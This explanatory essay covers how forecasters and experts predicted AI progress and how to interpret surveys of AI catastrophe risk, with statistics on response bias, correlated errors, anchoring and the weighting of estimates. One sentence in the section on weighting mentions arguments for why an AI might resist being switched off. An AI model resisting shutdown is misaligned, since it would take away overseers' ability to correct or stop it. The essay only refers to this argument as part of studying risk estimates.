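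Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

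In all these cases, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. That fits the idea that superforecasters generally expect slow change, though experts may also be too optimistic about their own fields. The superforecasters' caution made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on hydrogen. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate.

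### What follows from the misses

The experts predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters did. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than anyone expected, so the evidence in the experts' favor is probably closer to the factor of two to four that any single question gives.

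It doesn't follow that the experts are also right about extinction. An estimate of extinction risk depends on how soon AI becomes very capable and on what very capable AI would do. Test scores are evidence about how soon, but almost no evidence about what it would do. In the 2023 project, both sides put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 90%, yet their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than 100.

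Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, by their own reasoning. In the tournament, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. Anyone who accepted that reasoning and now expects AGI sooner should be more worried. But even if AGI by 2070 were certain, their median estimate would be about 1%, a third of the AI experts' figure.

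Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, but the accuracy scores also cover bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so the more worried forecasters could still be better at judging AI. Someone who foresaw the progress of language models but was too optimistic about hydrogen would get a middling score. Comparing forecasters on the AI questions alone would be fairer, but those questions have only four closely related outcomes, which are too few to separate skill from luck.

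Combining forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors tend to cancel when we take the median. But taking the median doesn't remove errors that most forecasters share. In 2022, almost everyone expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, so the median forecast was too slow as well. If experts share a mistaken assumption about extinction, surveying more of them won't correct it.

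The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

More recent forecasts have also mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and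 they reached 94% by September.

Todd's results also make it harder to dismiss company leaders' forecasts of progress as sales talk. The leaders had better information than most people and an obvious motive to exaggerate, and over this period the information seems to have mattered more. But they were forecasting test scores and revenue, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting catastrophes caused by AI.

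### Did anyone change their mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel offers a way to see how people responded to this progress. Its eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answer on a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each person spreads their probability over the levels, and the average gives an expected level.

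| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organised debate. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Experts and superforecasters therefore seem to have responded to events more than the public did.

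Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of them probably interpreted the events of the same nine months differently, but some of the movement may be noise, since few people could remember or reproduce an answer spread over ten levels.

Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. METR measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters also expected that by 2047 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, while experts expected this by 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower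 progress than the experts. They may have learned from being wrong, though LEAP's members are not necessarily the people who took part in the tournament.

Even these forecasts may prove too low. All three groups expected the longest task a model could complete with 80% success to reach three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR recorded a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

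The scale measures the size of AI's impact, and electricity and agriculture both score highly on it, so none of this shows that anyone has become more worried. The superforecasters raised their expectations the most, and they were also the most hopeful, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. LEAP asked about harm directly in its ninth round.

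### The public and the warnings of September 2026

Public opinion has moved differently. In September 2026, several of the best-known people in AI publicly warned about its risks. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call that month for a slowdown.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of such warnings. In an earlier poll of 1,287 adults, YouGov had already found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. More people could therefore move from concerned to very concerned than from unconcerned to concerned, so a poll that reports only the total could miss most of a warning's effect.

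Some of the rise may also not be specific to AI. Ipsos (2026) reported that British anxiety about technology in general had reached a record level that September. AI may be making people uneasy about technology, or people tired of technology may be extending that feeling to AI.

In the United States, concern about AI's risks depended heavily on party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. In the Wisconsin survey, however, about 85% of people in both parties called AI a risk to society. Americans of both parties therefore seem to agree that AI is risky but disagree about how serious the risk is.

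YouGov's longer series on AI ending humanity is more revealing because it covers three years in which liberals and conservatives both saw much more capable models arrive. From 2023 to 2026, liberals' odds of being concerned more than doubled, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. If new evidence about AI alone had driven the change, we would expect conservatives' concern to have changed more.

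That is some of the best evidence that political outlook affects how people respond to events, but it has limits. Liberals and conservatives follow different news sources, so they may have seen different evidence. Liberals may also have become more worried because they distrust the government that now oversees AI, or the executives who are close to it. Their concern would then be partly a judgement about who is in charge, which could be reasonable.

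The Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that, up to June 2026, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen, while the share who were more excited than concerned had fallen. Yet the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited had barely changed since August 2023. Both can be true because people under 30 are only about a fifth of adults. Even a ten-point rise among them would raise the national figure by about two points, and a small fall among older people would cancel it.

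Americans became more worried about AI in the same year that LEAP's public members barely changed their view of how much it would matter. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and LEAP's survey closed four months before the September polls. But it suggests that many people became more worried for reasons other than coming to expect more powerful AI. They may have changed their minds about who controls AI or whether it will benefit them.

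## How to read an expert survey of AI risk

A headline about an expert survey usually gives one number and leaves out most of the question. Someone who followed the subject in 2026 could have seen every figure in this table and concluded that the experts were guessing.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Period and condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the LEAP panel | Chance that AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if AI advances slowly | 2% (median) |
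| The same experts | The same event | By 2100, if AI advances rapidly | 10% (median) |
| The same experts | Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| 272 AI risk specialists | Chance that each of 24 risks causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | By late 2030, with no new precautions | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 (means) |
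| 59 AI safety leaders | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |

The LEAP figures come from the panel's ninth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The 272 specialists took part in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and its organisers surveyed them in February 2026.

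### Check the question

The effect of the question is clearest among people who answered more than one. LEAP's experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050. They gave a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then a 1% chance if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly. These estimates differ by a factor of 12 to 62, mainly because the second harm is larger. Different people answering the same question have usually differed less. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

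The threshold in the Delphi study is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI harms already cost more than $10 billion each year. Even the higher threshold may be reached soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI advances slowly. That adds up to about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of those losses, and a respondent added the five years together, cybercrime in one country would pass the threshold without any deaths.

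MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the Delphi study, opens by reporting that 18 of 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes", but defines that phrase only further down. Vague definitions are an old problem in this field. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that earlier definitions of AI risk had ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. The organisers of the 2022 tournament spent about six months on their definitions.

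The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI's help could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. In the extreme case where a single event would account for all of them, the chance would be 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

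The conditions attached to an estimate are also easy to leave out. A journalist could report the LEAP experts' 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century without mentioning that it applies only to a world where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of that world and an 80% chance of the slow-progress world, for which the experts' figure was 2%. The overall chance would then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. In the Delphi study, the specialists' 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities assumed that nobody takes new precautions. It fell to 12% when they assumed "pragmatic" precautions.

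The safety leaders' question asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment without mentioning AI, and one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad. A future in which humanity survived but AI systems ran the world would count towards the leaders' 25% but not towards LEAP's 10%, so the two figures could both be right.

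The leaders' median is still five times the 5% that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers for a fairly similar outcome. That difference probably has more to do with who answered.

### Check who replied

Suppose 30% of the 1,000 researchers in a field are concerned about catastrophe. A survey team writes to all 1,000, and 12% of the concerned researchers reply, compared with 6% of the rest. The team gets 36 replies from concerned researchers and 42 from the others, and reports that 46% of the field is concerned.

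The odds form makes the error easier to see:

**odds among the replies = true odds × ratio of the two reply rates**

The true odds are 30:70 and the ratio is 2, which gives 60:70, or 46%. Writing to 100,000 researchers would produce the same 46% with a much smaller margin of error, so the larger survey would look more reliable and be just as wrong. A reader can also run the calculation backwards from the reported 46%:

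| How likely concerned people were to reply, compared with others | True share who are concerned |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 63% |
| Equally likely | 46% |
| Twice as likely | 30% |
| Three times as likely | 22% |

One way to test a conclusion from a survey is to check whether it would still hold if some people were more likely to reply than others. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be about 31%. That would still be a large minority of the field, but no longer about half.

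A low response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't prove it. If both groups replied at a rate of 2%, the survey would still be accurate on average. With 15% replying, the 47% represents about 7 of every 100 people invited, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 92%, though neither extreme is plausible.

The Delphi team invited 826 experts, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more concerned than other experts.

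Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Specialists in AI weapons may well think them more dangerous than other experts do. But specialists aren't always the most alarmed. When all the participants named their top three concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, while its specialists' severity ratings had put it 20th. The two questions were different, so the difference in rank may not be due to specialism.

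The organisers selected the safety leaders before the survey by inviting people who work on existential risk, and they published answers only from those who consented. One reader objected that many invitations went to people who already shared a set of views, and that widely read memos at the event promoted one of those views before the poll. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% is good evidence of what people in this community think but very weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

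### Check how far respondents share an outlook

A survey with no selection effect can still be a poor guide to the danger if respondents tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as precise as the average of the people surveyed:

**effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

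Here *n* is the number of respondents and *r* is the average correlation between two respondents' errors. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents. If *r* were 0.1, the effective sample size would be 2,778 / (1 + 277.7), or about 10.

| Respondents | If the correlation is 0.01 | If it is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 37 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 272 | 73 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

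If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent estimates, however many people respond. An average from 59 people is almost as accurate as one from 2,778. The usual margin of error ignores this correlation. If one researcher's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 2,778 independent estimates would typically be off by about 0.4 points, but the average of ten would be off by about 6.

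The 0.1 correlation between experts' errors is only an assumption. Nobody can measure errors about extinction, because nobody knows the true probability. But there is reason to doubt that the correlation is zero. Nearly everyone in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts within one field had strongly correlated beliefs. Experts can hold correlated beliefs without making correlated errors, though, since they might agree because they are right.

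People may also copy each other's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses a 5% risk from a new kind of engineered bacteria. Other thinkers read the guess and settle near it, and everyone else then takes 5% to be the moderate view. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. Delphi studies show participants each other's answers, which helps to clear up misunderstandings but makes the final answers less independent than those from the first round.

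The formula matters only to someone using the survey as evidence of how dangerous AI is. 2,778 replies are far better than 59 for finding out what AI researchers believe.

Including people whose mistakes are likely to differ may be a cheap way to improve a survey. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.1 between people in the same profession and none between people in different professions. Fifty people from each of two professions would then be worth about 17 independent judges, while a survey of one profession could not be worth more than 10, however many people it included.

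Experts may also share a flawed argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. They use estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case. The same point applies to AI. Suppose an argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from AI, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

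The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 90% chance, but who thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong and would say 5% if it were, should say about 65%. A thousand experts who all rely on the same argument share any flaw in it, so their agreement does little to remove this doubt.

### Check the answer format

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test on the public, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 2% in the percentage format and 1 in 30 million in the "1-in-X" format. The medians for extinction from any cause were 5% and 1 in 15 million. Before answering in the 1-in-X format, people had seen examples ranging from a coin toss to the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes an American president.

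titotal argues that anchoring could work in both directions. The rare events may have pulled estimates down, while a percentage may suggest a number between 1 and 99 and so pull them up. The two medians are so far apart that, whatever the true figure is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. People can also have trouble reading the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take a 1-in-700 chance to be larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. Some of the Institute's respondents may have made the same mistake and written a huge X to mean a huge danger.

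The percentage format isn't reliable either. In the American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, compared with the Institute's 2%.

For expert surveys, it matters more whether the question format affects experts, which people debated beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its results. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because the experts had already thought through their views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed the public's answers by a factor of 600,000, it could change experts' answers by a factor of 1,000. The headline might then be that experts see a 1-in-50,000 chance.

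*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes specialists who marked probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line from 0 to 1. They were uncomfortable with the scale and seemed to space their marks partly to look neat. Their knowledge of the disease evidently didn't stop the layout from influencing their answers, though distorting the spacing is a much smaller effect than changing an answer a thousandfold.

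However, titotal shows that AI experts' estimates of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so at least some experts will give extremely small numbers. Grace and colleagues got similar medians from three wordings, but all three asked for percentages, so the similarity doesn't show whether asking for percentages affects the answers.

titotal also describes a "humility bias". An invented friend, Ed, knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the one under Yellowstone has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be more than 95% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. An AI researcher who has never thought about extinction could reach 5% in the same way. On the other hand, geologists have a record of past eruptions, and nobody has a record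 of past superintelligences, so it's less clear that 5% would be a mistake.

An experiment could settle much of this. The Institute changed the format and the examples together, and a commenter on the announcement suggested separating them by giving some people percentages with rare examples and others "1 in X" with common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. If researchers tested all four combinations on both experts and the public, they could see whether the format or the examples mattered, and to whom. Until someone does this, a median of 5% from experts is good evidence that many of them don't dismiss the risk, but poor evidence that they believe it is 5% rather than 0.5%.

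### Decide whose estimates to weight

Readers often want to combine several groups' estimates into one number, which means deciding how much weight to give each group. Suppose safety specialists put the risk at 25%, AI researchers at 3% and superforecasters at 0.4%. The table shows the combined estimate when all three groups get equal weight and when one group gets half the total weight. It uses both the ordinary mean and the mean of the logarithms of the odds, which treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as a move from 1% to 10%.

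| Weights | Ordinary mean | Mean of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 3% |
| Half to safety specialists | 13% | 6% |
| Half to AI researchers | 8% | 3% |
| Half to superforecasters | 7% | 2% |

The type of average matters about as much as the weights. The ordinary mean stays high whatever the weights because the 25% dominates it. A report that gives a pooled estimate but not the averaging method therefore omits one of the most important facts.

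People who build AI systems know how the systems fail and what the next ones might do, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. The objection to relying on their technical expertise is that a catastrophe also depends on governments, companies and armies, which they don't study.

*Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, after the last outcomes were known in 2022. Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise seems to help with some long-range questions and not others. The best approach is to give AI researchers' answers more weight on what AI will be able to do and less on how societies will respond.

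**Familiarity with the arguments.** Someone who has never heard why an AI might resist being switched off can't have weighed the argument, and many experts in Field's survey didn't know the relevant concepts well. That is a reason to give more weight to experts who know the arguments. But people who find the first arguments convincing are more likely to read the rest, so this weighting may just favour those who are already convinced. Organisers could reduce this problem by testing whether people can explain both sides, as participants in the 2023 project had to. The sceptics in that project would have passed and kept their full weight.

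A forecasting record is the only basis that rests on demonstrated skill at prediction, but that skill may not carry over to rare events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for it are hard to find.

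If one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.4% chance, there is about a 5% chance that none of them happens if the first is right, and about a 67% chance if the second is right. So we would need about a hundred comparable questions to tell the two apart with any confidence, and there aren't that many about human extinction. Within the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no relation to estimates of long-term risk.

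A defender of weighting forecasts by the forecaster's record can reply that a good record is still evidence of careful thinking, and that forecasters can build one by predicting AI's progress in the meantime. This weighting need not favour the sceptics either. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed some of the strongest performers in an annual forecasting contest, including the team Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, and noted that they gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny.

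Counting every respondent equally is simple, and it stops analysts from choosing weights that give the answer they want. However, the result then depends on who was invited. In a pool of 90 AI researchers and 10 superforecasters, the researchers have 90% of the weight. Analysts can instead give each group equal weight, which also makes sense if people within a group tend to share errors, but someone still has to choose the groups.

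Of these, weighting by technical expertise has the best support on the technical parts of the problem, where there is some evidence that experts do better. No basis for weighting estimates of the final probability has much support, so it is usually better to compare the groups' medians than to rely on a pooled figure.

### What a survey should ask and publish

Much of the work above is guesswork that organisers could make unnecessary. At a minimum, they should publish:

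- the exact wording of each question, with its threshold, deadline and conditions
- the invitation, and the number of people who received it and replied through each route
- the median, the mean and the full spread of answers
- in a Delphi study, the answers from before participants saw each other's
- anonymised individual answers, so that others can reweight them

The Forecasting Research Institute's launch of LEAP shows why the wording of a question matters. One question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of those three scenarios. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. She would then answer 20% for a scenario she thinks has no chance. Outside readers spotted the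 problem because they could see the question, and the Institute corrected its report.

Organisers should also ask every respondent about several sizes of harm, from 50 deaths to extinction, so that readers can compare answers from the same people. They should assign the answer format at random and, if they ask about scenarios, ask how likely each one is.

Surveys of experts rarely ask about religion, politics, membership in movements or prior exposure to the arguments. These questions would help to show whether disagreements follow worldview, and would let readers correct for who replied. Suppose that 40% of a survey's respondents belong to a movement that worries about existential risk and give an average estimate of 20%, while the others average 4%. The survey's mean is 10.4%. If the survey asked about membership, and the organisers know that the movement makes up only 5% of the field,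 they can recalculate the mean as 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.8%.

Survey organisers should ask people how much they have read about AI risk before asking for any estimates, which the Harvard survey did not do. Questions about religion and politics belong at the end, so that they don't prompt people to answer as members of a group. These questions should be optional, and organisers should publish the answers only in broad categories, because a religion and a job title could be enough to identify someone in a survey of 59 well-known people.
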